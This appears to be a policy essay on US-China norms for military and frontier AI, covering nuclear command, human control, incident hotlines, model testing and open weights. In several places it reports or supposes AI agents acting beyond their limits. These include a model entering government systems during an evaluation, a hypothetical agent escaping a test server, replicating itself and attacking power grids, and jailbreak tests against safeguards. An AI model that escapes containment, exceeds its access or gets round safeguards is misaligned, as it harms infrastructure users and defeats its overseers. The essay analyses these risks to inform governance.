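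A fairer test is whether states have ever limited something they wanted. The closest case is the treaty on missile defenses that Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1972. Both countries could build such defenses, and both kept to the limits for most of thirty years, except for one radar that the Soviet Union later admitted was a violation. The treaty ended only when the United States withdrew in 2002. It is a real but partial counterexample to the view that great powers restrain only useless weapons. Kieninger notes that MIRVs allowed an attacker to overwhelm any defense with more warheads than it could stop. The two governments had left MIRVs unlimited, and these were making the defenses they agreed to limit less useful.

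Kissinger and Allison's claim that no great power has ever given up a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival fits all eight cases. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally, but because it had a nuclear arsenal, it did not need them to survive. A government that thought superintelligence would decide the balance of power would be in a different position.

Militaries gave up the lasers partly because they expected to lose their monopoly, so the choice was between everyone having the weapon and nobody having it. Nixon and Kissinger faced a similar choice over MIRVs but overestimated how long the United States would stay ahead. In 1979 Kissinger told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. A country that leads in AI has more reason to accept a limit if it expects rivals to catch up soon, and Anthropic's founder expected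 them to match Mythos within a year. But leaders tend to be confident in their lead while they have it, as Bessent seems to be now.

### Are blinding lasers a model for AI?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, often cite the ban on blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that the ban proved states could outlaw a weapon before anybody used it, without holding back related civilian technology. The organization conceded that autonomous weapons were far more revolutionary than lasers but thought this made an early ban more urgent.

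Crootof replied that this was why the comparison fails. She combined her study of past bans with a similar one by the legal scholar Sean Watts and listed twelve conditions that help a ban succeed. For example, a ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon is ineffective or has substitutes, resembles weapons that states have already regulated, and has not yet been adopted by armies. It also helps if the ban's scope is clear and others can identify violations. Blinding lasers met most of these conditions, but autonomous weapons clearly met only one, which was public concern strong enough to drive a campaign. Autonomous weapons were already in use, they could react faster than any person, and outsiders could not easily tell whether a machine or a human had chosen the target.

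Defining autonomous weapons was another obstacle to restricting them. In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), Crootof complained that nobody had offered a coherent definition of autonomy in weapons for the purposes of the law of war. Without one, a government could sign a ban and then define autonomy so that the ban covered none of its existing weapons.

Human Rights Watch may be right that a more dangerous weapon makes a ban more desirable, but that doesn't make states more willing to accept one. The eight cases support Crootof on what states will do. Submarines were more useful than blinding lasers and did more harm, and the attempt to restrain them failed.

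Most of the conditions also count against a ban on superintelligence. Superintelligence would be uniquely effective if it worked, has no close precedent, and would disrupt armies and societies, and nobody can define it precisely. Kreps and colleagues broadly agree that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. Lamberth and Scharre think a ban on all military AI would be as unrealistic as a promise by nineteenth-century governments not to industrialize, though they see some hope for limits on particular uses.

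A rule that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon does much better on Crootof's list. It is narrow, both governments already say they want a human to make that decision, and human officers are an obvious substitute for the machine. It resembles the laser ban in these ways and in taking away little that governments want, but violations would be much harder to detect.

States may be willing to regulate weapons they refuse to prohibit, as they did with nuclear weapons. For autonomous weapons, Crootof preferred a framework agreement, to which governments could add separate rules on questions such as accountability and proliferation as they agreed on each. Industrial-age diplomats needed similar patience. Lamberth and Scharre count more than 15 meetings on arms control among the leading military powers between 1868 and 1938, and describe the results as modest.

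## What would human control of military decisions require?

The person who gives a military order controls the decision only if they have some way to check whether the AI's account of events is right, and enough time to do so. Without these conditions, both governments could hand AI nearly all the work that leads up to an order and still say that a human gave it. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen covers "major military actions", a term nobody has defined. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

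### From sensor to launch

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into steps and looking for the risks in each. His essay is part of a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. For a country that believes it is under nuclear attack, the steps look roughly like this:

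| Step | What happens | What AI could do | What a person could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars pick up heat or objects in flight | Discard signals it classes as noise | Look at the raw data |
| Warning | A command center decides whether the signals show a missile launch | Raise the alarm | Confirm or cancel it |
| Assessment | Officers estimate how many missiles are coming, from where and at what | Merge sensor data with intelligence and attach a probability | Question the estimate |
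| Advice | Commanders give the leader options | Rank the options and predict the enemy's response | Add or reject options |
| Authorization | The leader gives an order and proves their identity | Verify the leader's codes | Decide |
| Launch | Crews carry out the order | Assign targets and plan flight paths | Fire or refuse |

The Lima statement plainly covers authorization. It probably covers launch too, since a machine that fired without an order would have made the decision itself. But a government could automate the first four steps completely and still keep its promise.

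Those early steps may matter most, because people at later steps see only the information passed on to them. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the report. An officer who received only a finished assessment, with a probability attached, would have had less evidence for judging whether the alarm was real.

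Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection, thinks the problem is much larger than who controls "the button". AI enters nuclear forces at many points where people and machines work together, so the two governments have to manage a whole system rather than a few dangerous tools.

Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants the two countries to weigh the benefits as well. Software that recognized reflected sunlight, for instance, would have spared Petrov his decision. American commanders take a similar view. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

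### Ten minutes to decide

Suppose a leader learns of an apparent attack ten minutes before it would destroy the country's missile silos. (The numbers here are invented.) Reaching the advisers takes two minutes, the briefing takes three, and sending an authenticated order takes two, which leaves three minutes for the decision. An AI system has merged the satellite and radar data, reported an attack and ranked three possible responses.

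Suppose the system catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000, and that the chance of an attack on any given day of this crisis is 1 in 10,000. Over 10,000 such days, the system would raise about ten false alarms and one correct alarm. An alarm would therefore mean a real attack only about 9% of the time, even though a briefer could truthfully tell the leader that the system catches 99% of attacks.

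Militaries guard against this by checking alarms against a different kind of sensor. If satellites and radar each had these error rates and failed for unrelated reasons, an alarm from both would mean a real attack about 99% of the time. But if one AI system interprets the data from both, a flaw in its training could make it misread both at once. The second alarm would then add almost no evidence, and the chance of a real attack might still be close to 9% even though the leader would see two sensors agreeing.

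Analysts would need far longer than three minutes to check the system's assessment, so in practice the system determines whether an attack is happening. The leader can decide whether to trust that assessment and choose from a list of responses the system has ranked. A human still gives the order, so the government has kept the Lima promise.

A leader could have much more control than this, but that depends mostly on choices people make years earlier. Engineers could build at least one warning channel that reaches the leader without passing through AI. Officers could explain in advance how often the system is wrong and rehearse rejecting its advice. Procedures could treat silence or a lost connection as a refusal to launch. More time to decide would help most, and that depends more on weapons than on software. A leader whose submarines would survive an attack can wait to see whether the missiles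 land.

AI could also take that time away without being involved in the order. Qi warns that better reconnaissance might let the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. A government that doubted its forces would survive could then face a "use it or lose it" choice. A rule about who gives the order would not limit reconnaissance, which is one reason Qi also wants pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. China has made such a pledge, but the United States has not.

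The United States had already made a broader commitment than the one in Lima. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" includes warning, assessment and advice. If the two governments jointly adopted that word, the rule would cover the steps where AI is most likely to be used, though they would still have to agree on which actions are critical.

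### "Major military actions"

Bessent's phrase is harder to apply than the nuclear rule, because armed forces already use AI for much of what the phrase might cover. "Major" could refer to the size of an operation or to its consequences. A single drone sinking a Taiwanese patrol boat would be a small operation, but its consequences could be enormous. It is also unclear whether a person must be involved throughout an operation or only when it starts.

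Cyber operations are probably the most urgent case, since AI models have already broken into a hardened test network without human help. An officer might approve an operation against a port and leave an AI agent to choose which computers to enter. If the agent got from the port's computers into a military command network, no human would have decided to attack that network. The attack might not even count as a military action if an intelligence agency was running the agent.

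Drone swarms make it hard to define what counts as a decision. A commander might launch 200 drones that divide the targets among themselves in flight. This satisfies one of Bessent's two versions of the rule, because a person launched the operation, but no person chose any of the targets. An army that faces heavy jamming also has a strong reason to let its drones keep fighting after they lose contact.

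A rule on human control can be too strict for missile defense. Guns that protect ships from incoming missiles have to fire within seconds, so crews switch them to automatic and watch. Bessent's other version, which covers every military decision, would end that practice, and neither navy would agree to that. A workable rule would let a person authorize automatic fire for a limited time and place. Even then, supervision can be weak. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen, because the system misidentified both aircraft as missiles and crews with little time to react trusted it.

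Target selection raises the same problem on a larger scale. The US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to media investigations cited by the Guardian and summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). A human could approve every decision at that rate, but one officer working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. Fifty officers sharing the work would have three minutes for each, enough to look at an image but probably not to find out who was inside a building.

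Others have proposed stricter wording. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit both autonomous weapons that target people and any whose workings and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, as Edwards reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). Türk's second test suits these cases better than Bessent's wording because it depends on what the person understands and can do, not just on whether someone took part. It would be hard to meet with modern neural networks because even their designers can't fully explain their behavior.

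### American and Chinese rules at home

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each target. It exempts cyber tools, and some defensive systems, such as those that protect ships from missiles, can skip the senior review. Autonomous weapons still have no agreed definition eleven years after Crootof's complaint, as Tan wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

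Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants more of these weapons quickly. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) describes a 30 November memo that calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build affordable unmanned forces rapidly and at scale. Officers whose job is to field drones fast will have little reason to interpret "appropriate" strictly, although nothing in the mission conflicts with the directive or with Bessent's account of Shenzhen.

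China has set out its position mainly in diplomatic papers. In a 2021 paper on military AI, Beijing urged all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible. A 2022 paper describes a class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons that are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be switched off once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to count, so adding an off switch would exclude it. Militaries would have little reason to want a weapon that did meet the definition.

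Qi finds the two countries' positions compatible in spirit and calls China's approach the more explicitly regulatory. That seems generous to China, because he cites no Chinese rule that binds officers and engineers the way the US directive binds American ones. The overlap is limited. Both governments want to prevent accidents and misuse, and neither insists that a person approve each strike. The United States has a review procedure but forbids no class of weapon. China has described a class of weapon it considers forbidden, but it hasn't published a comparable procedure.

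The two governments could borrow from each other. In a joint statement, they could promise to review autonomous weapons before fielding them and not to field any that their operators cannot switch off. This would require little of either country, but it would give officers definite rules to put in their manuals.

### The multilateral record

In multilateral talks, both governments have mostly avoided commitments. In November 2025 a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution encouraging work on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, which had supported similar resolutions in the two previous years, voted against it, and China abstained. In February 2026 about 85 countries attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 endorsed its declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The United States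 had endorsed the previous summit's document, in Seoul in 2024, but China had not.

The main event was the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the agreement under which states banned blinding lasers. It opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that about 100 states favored legally binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

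Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, as Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, described how the text was cut back in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). At about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. A group of government experts now has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

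Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the American delegates looked for a consensus. Both accounts may be right, since the United States wanted a non-binding result and could leave most of the blocking to Russia.

According to the same summary, China was among the states that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. Its position was more favorable than Washington's, but Beijing gave up little by taking it, because Russia's opposition made a protocol unlikely and China's own definition would exempt nearly every weapon an army might want.

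The Americans also said in Geneva that Trump and Xi had that week discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. This gives some support to Bessent's account, though it comes from the same government. It is also a weaker claim, because it describes a discussion rather than an agreement and concerns autonomous weapons rather than major military actions. In one week, the United States claimed an understanding with China on human control and resisted a binding rule on much the same subject. The two positions are compatible if Washington wants a promise between two leaders that it can interpret for itself, which would also fit Kratsios's objection to global governance.

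### Extending the nuclear rule

One of Sun's two proposals for building on the Lima statement is to bring in other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and to promote the principle jointly at the United Nations. Britain and France should be easy to persuade, since they made a similar commitment with the United States in 2022. Russia would be harder to persuade, judging by its conduct in Geneva. The United States has also wavered. It included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in the first version of its declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but had dropped it when it opened the declaration to other countries that November. A statement by five powers would still leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

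Sun also proposes extending the principle to other strategic systems with high deterrent value. He would leave the definition to Track 2 talks at first. Candidates might include anti-satellite weapons, long-range conventional missiles and cyberattacks on command networks. An attack on early-warning satellites, for example, could look like the start of a nuclear war even if it involved no nuclear weapons. This extension would probably be more useful than extra signatures on the nuclear statement, because governments may want to automate some of these systems. It would also be harder to agree on for the same reason.

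Sun would rather deepen principles the two governments already share than rush into substantive military talks, because nuclear forces are so sensitive that neither side will reveal much about them. But he thinks Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president creates an opening.

### Does the rule forbid anything?

A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches may forbid only what neither government intends to do. That objection is probably correct today for the final launch order, since no president or general secretary wants a machine that could start a nuclear war without their approval.

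But intentions can change. In the 1980s, Soviet planners feared an American strike that would kill their leaders before they could respond. They considered a fully automatic retaliation system but instead built Perimeter, which left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. A government with the same fear might reconsider full automation as AI becomes more reliable. Qi also expects each new deployment by one country to push the other to match it. If machines came to interpret warnings faster and more accurately than people, officers would have to justify keeping a human in the chain.

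States can make the promise more easily before anyone finds that argument persuasive. But keeping it would require sacrifice just when it began to matter, and states have seldom kept such promises about weapons they valued. An early promise might strengthen the officials who want to keep a human in the chain, but it could not guarantee their success.

The two governments could better answer the objection with a rule that forbids something. If they applied human control to "informing" a nuclear decision, both militaries would have to keep people working on warning and assessment even where software could replace them. For conventional forces, they could drop the word "major" and promise that a person will approve any attack on the other country's territory, satellites or command networks, however small. This promise would cover the cyber agent that moved beyond the port, because it depends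 on the target, not the operation's size. Neither government has proposed it, and military cyber units might object that software defending a network cannot wait for permission before striking back at an attacker's computers.

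## What could the two countries agree about accidents and misuse?

A rule that people must approve every attack does not address attacks that nobody ordered. In September, the two governments promised a channel for communicating about incidents, partly to deal with such accidents. The channel would help both countries regardless of which one leads in AI. So would shared ways of testing models, keeping dangerous ones from criminals, and refusing to help anyone make biological or chemical weapons. Of these measures, sending warnings and refusing to help with such weapons would require the least of either government. Open-weight models are the main difficulty because developers can no longer control who uses a model, or how, once they have published it.

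### What an alert would need

An alert won't be much use until the two governments agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, who sends and receives the message, how quickly, and what each side does next. They have published nothing definite on these points, though there are hints about the first two. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported before the September summit that the two governments wanted a common view of major risks, such as agents that escape control. The American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security.

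The threshold is hard to set because an incident that does little damage can still look like an attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The damage was minor, but if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Beijing would have found an American system there without knowing who had sent it. For incidents that cross the border, whether the other government could mistake them for an attack is a better threshold than the amount of damage. The threshold could be higher for accidents that stay within one country.

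The deadline depends on companies, because they usually learn of an accident first. Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists makes this point about arms control notices, in which governments report their own actions. Al-Sayed (2026) points out in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that some recent AI break-ins came to light only because companies reported them. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents and counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. Under China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, and most others have four hours.

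It is also unclear who would answer an AI alert. China's Foreign Ministry has made AI a formal responsibility of its arms control department, while the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share the work in Washington, according to Reuters. The Treasury has led the American side of the talks, but it doesn't monitor computer networks. The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which already exchanges messages with Russia around the clock, could also handle AI alerts if Beijing set up a counterpart.

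Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries also lack a common understanding of how to respond to an alert. The country sending the alert should at least try to stop the system and keep the other country informed. It is harder to say whether the country receiving the alert should hold back from retaliating.

### An escaped agent, with and without a warning

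Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that finds flaws in software. The agent gets out through a badly configured server, copies itself to rented computers and starts breaking into the networks of power companies, including one in Guangdong.

| Hours after the escape | Without the channel | With the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two million homes in Guangdong lose power | Two million homes in Guangdong lose power |
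| 5 | The company discovers the escape and calls its lawyers | The company discovers the escape and calls the American alert office |
| 6 | Chinese investigators trace the break-in to American servers | Washington sends a first notice saying that an AI agent is loose and that no government ordered the attack |
| 8 | The Chinese military prepares to disable an American power network | Washington sends a way to shut the agent out, and Chinese engineers find that it works |
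| 12 | Beijing strikes back, and Washington sees an unprovoked attack | Beijing protests and demands compensation |

The channel doesn't prevent the blackout, and it helps only if Beijing believes the notice. A government that had ordered the attack might also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese leaders initially think there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. An innocent government would always send a denial, but an attacker would send one 80% of the time. The denial then lowers the probability only to about 44%. If the notice also contains a working method for stopping the agent, which an attacker would share only 10% of the time, the probability falls to about 9%.

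The technical details matter more than the phone line, but they are also what Washington would least like to share. If the agent had used an unknown flaw in common software, describing the flaw would let Chinese hackers use it elsewhere. A 2021 Chinese rule already requires companies to report newly found flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American analysts suspect that state hackers see the reports. Washington could first share the addresses to block and the passwords to cancel, then describe the flaw once engineers had fixed it.

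The last column of the table also assumes that the company calls the government at once. If the company took the 15 days that California allows for most incidents, the notice would arrive two weeks after the retaliation. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. That is slightly overstated, since a company may call voluntarily and a government may detect an accident itself. But Washington can't promise prompt warnings while it depends on companies to volunteer them.

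Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, whose proposals Reuters reported, worries about an even faster sequence. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A promise not to strike back for, say, 24 hours after a notice would give people time to investigate. But an attacker could send a false notice to gain the same 24 hours. The promise could therefore cover only action against computers in the other country, leaving the recipient free to block and disconnect anything on its own networks.

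### What the Cold War agreements did

Ten weeks without published details of the AI channel is not unusually slow compared with the creation of the US-Soviet hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach John F. Kennedy. The United States proposed a direct link that December, and the Soviet Union accepted it in April 1963, while other arms control talks were making no progress (Stanley Center, 2020). The two countries signed the agreement in June.

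The 1963 hotline was a text link between Washington and Moscow. Each government agreed to maintain its own end and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither had to send anything. *Hotline*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the American view that the link should generally be for emergencies, such as a military crisis developing too fast for normal diplomacy. It proved useful in the Middle East war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading there were going to investigate. The message explained something the Soviets could see but might have misread, and an AI alert would have much the same purpose.

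The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents also required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless. Both governments also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their warning systems and to give notice of missile launches beyond their own territory toward the other country, according to PNND, a network of parliamentarians. There is little evidence of the agreement's effect. When a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles caught fire off Bermuda in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev quickly assured Ronald Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. But his government had been slow to admit the Chernobyl disaster that April, and embarrassment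 over that may explain his candor better than the agreement does.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to prevent accidents between the American and Soviet navies. In May 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. Under the agreement, ships had to keep clear of each other and could not simulate attacks, and each navy gave three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea. Naval officers met every year to review what had gone wrong. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. US-Soviet relations had been poor for several years by then, so the improvement probably didn't depend on political goodwill. But the agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations, such as the one in 1988 when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in waters Moscow claimed.

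The 1971 agreement is the best model for the wording of an AI alert. It covers "unexplained" incidents, so the sender can give a warning before knowing the cause, and it requires the sender to act on the danger. It is a weaker model in that governments owned the weapons it covered, whereas companies develop advanced AI. A useful addition, based on the naval agreement, would be for companies to test hacking agents only on isolated networks and for engineers from both countries to meet each year to review accidents.

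In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their risk reduction centers, which date from 1987, for questions about cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration sent a warning about election interference through the centers in October 2016, but Russia denied responsibility and the dispute continued.

### Unanswered calls

China has often failed to answer American calls during crises. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane in 2001, the US ambassador had trouble getting anyone to talk to him. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), Isaac Kardon called it "a heroic assumption" that China's military would answer the phone in a crisis.

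Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes China's silence to its hierarchy. According to Reuters, she wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. Chinese officials have also suspected that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China, so the silence may be deliberate. Kardon says that calls can reduce unintended escalation but can't resolve the conflict over those operations. The two countries signed rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to October 2023.

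Some calls have gone through. General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. A warning about an escaped American AI agent would be similar, because Beijing would want the information and wouldn't need to reply. Warning of a Chinese accident would be harder, since Beijing would have to admit a failure before its leaders had agreed on what to say.

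A written notice could reduce this problem because it doesn't require anyone to pick up a phone. The two governments could also agree in advance on a standard first message saying that an incident is under investigation, which a duty officer could send without waiting for the leadership. Al-Sayed sees a benefit in short, formatted messages like this because governments have to sort out technical and organizational questions beforehand. The message still has to reach the right people. In 1995 Norway told Russia about a research rocket launch, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, and Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated when they detected the rocket. For AI, the military needs the alert as quickly as the diplomats do, so the memorandum on military crisis communications that ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes should connect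 the military and diplomatic channels.

### Testing before release

Tests before release could prevent some accidents. In the Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander want officials from the two countries to compare how they assess the risk that models will help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or make errors that could cause catastrophic damage to infrastructure. The two sides would also exchange techniques for making models do what users intend and for keeping them inside safe environments. Neither country's testing would depend on the other's. The international network of AI safety institutes launched in November 2024 without China, so this cooperation would need a separate forum.

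The two governments ask different things of AI companies at home. The American order of June 2026 encourages developers to provide early access but doesn't require it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public certain services. The national standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, most of them to do with content, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It contains little about whether a model can hack a power grid or help design a pathogen. Both governments could therefore truthfully say that companies test their models before release, while referring to quite different tests.

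The two countries could share general methods with little risk. Test questions are more sensitive, because developers can train a model to pass them, and a good score then means very little. Results for an unreleased model would show a competitor how far a company had got, and a list of failures would help attackers get around the model's safeguards. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details. For example, officials could compare tests they no longer use.

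A stronger norm would commit each government to making its companies test frontier models for an agreed list of dangers, with each country choosing its own tests. China would have to broaden its assessments, and the United States would have to turn a voluntary scheme into a legal duty, which is unlikely for now given Trump's reluctance about guardrails.

### Keeping models from criminals and terrorists

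After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as Brookings reported. One precedent is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004 with both countries voting in favor. It obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Under an AI version, the two governments would exchange standards for guarding a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work) and for checking customers. They could also warn each other when someone stole a model or a criminal group was using one.

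Existing American controls mainly target foreigners. On 12 June 2026 Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares Mythos for defensive work, had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries by July, none of them Chinese. These restrictions block legitimate Chinese users, such as hospitals, as well as criminals. China requires companies that offer generative AI services to verify users' identities, but that doesn't help with models that people run on their own computers.

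Sharing security standards is risky because a precise account of how a company protects its weights would help somebody steal them, and Washington regards Chinese state hackers as likely thieves. It is also hard to say who counts as a "non-state actor". In 2020 American prosecutors charged several Chinese hackers with crimes for profit and said that one had boasted of being close to China's security ministry. A promise covering criminals would mean little if each government could protect the ones it found useful. The two governments could still agree on general standards, and on warnings about groups that neither of them protects.

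### Biological and chemical weapons

A rule that AI models must refuse to help anyone make biological or chemical weapons is the most promising norm on misuse. It extends older bans that both countries have joined, and it concerns bodily harm to innocent people, which Finnemore and Sikkink associate with successful norms. The Soviet Union's violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is less worrying here because Moscow wanted the weapons for itself, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing has much to gain from a terrorist group having them.

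Under such a rule, officials would agree on what kinds of requests a model should refuse, such as requests for instructions for making a pathogen spread more easily. They would also compare tests of whether a model gives real help beyond what a search engine offers. American and Chinese laws already punish people who make such weapons, but the safeguards in AI models depend heavily on company policy. Anthropic built Fable 5 to block sensitive questions about biology. China's official framework on AI safety, revised in September 2025, lists the misuse of knowledge about such weapons as a risk but doesn't bind companies.

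Models can differ widely in how well their safeguards prevent misuse. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing center reported that, when testers used a common trick to get past safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Those models are now old, and the testing center belongs to a rival government, but anyone with access to the models could repeat the test.

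The tests themselves could be dangerous in the wrong hands, because a good set of questions about making a pathogen shows which steps are hard, and the correct answers explain how to do them. Governments could exchange the categories and the pass marks but keep the questions secret. They are more likely to disagree about what models should refuse to answer, because much of the same knowledge goes into vaccines. A country whose models had strict refusals might frustrate its own biologists while its competitor's kept working, so the rule would need an exception for approved laboratories, and the governments would have to agree on how to approve them.

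### Why open weights make this hard

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, check customers and shut the model down. It loses these powers once it publishes the weights, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals without the company knowing. Brookings describes China's models as almost all open source, so rules that work only for closed models would apply mostly to American companies.

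Open weights also complicate the incident channel. Bessent has said that each government should report serious incidents involving its own models. If criminals in Europe used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might not hear of the attack until Washington did. A more workable rule would require each government to report what it learns about attacks launched from its territory, wherever the model came from.

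MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep limits on open models out of the talks. Chinese companies publish their models to win wide adoption at home and abroad, and Beijing would see American pressure as a way of holding them back. Washington would also be asking for limits it doesn't impose itself. A US government report in July 2024 advised against restricting open models, and the Trump administration's 2025 action plan praised their "geostrategic value". MacCarthy and Schonander would still let experts work together on making open models safer, which they consider an unsolved technical problem.

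Researchers have made some progress on that problem. In 2025, a team from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from small models' training data. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The two governments could study this method together without asking any company to stop publishing its models. The method would probably do less to prevent hacking, because a model that writes good software has already learned much of what it needs to attack software.

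Leaving open weights off the agenda is sensible for a first round of talks but becomes harder to defend as the models improve. If an open-weight model matched Mythos, anyone could download a model with abilities that Washington now reserves for approved users, and Chinese networks would be as exposed as American ones. The two governments could then agree to test models for a few extreme dangers before developers published the weights, and to delay publication while defenders fixed the flaws a model had found. That would restrict the most dangerous releases without requiring China to give up open models.

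## Could each side promise not to use superintelligence against the other?

Shared tests and warnings deal with unintended harm, but a government far ahead in AI might also harm the other on purpose. The two could promise not to do this, but a country strong enough for its rival to need the promise would also be strong enough to break it. The promise is most believable while the rival can still strike back, so the most valuable norm is probably one against attacking nuclear command systems. A norm against attacking data centers would be harder to agree on, because some American strategists want to deter a rush to build superintelligence by threatening such attacks.

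### What a leader could do with its lead

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. Patell and Guest use a stricter definition, under which the state must also be able to keep that position indefinitely. They are not sure such an advantage is possible, but a rival might fear one anyway.

The advantage would come from the gap between the two countries' abilities. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that reaching superintelligence a week early would not bring supremacy. But the gap could widen quickly if AI systems took over the research that produces better AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call this an "intelligence recursion" in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and think it could make a small lead overwhelming.

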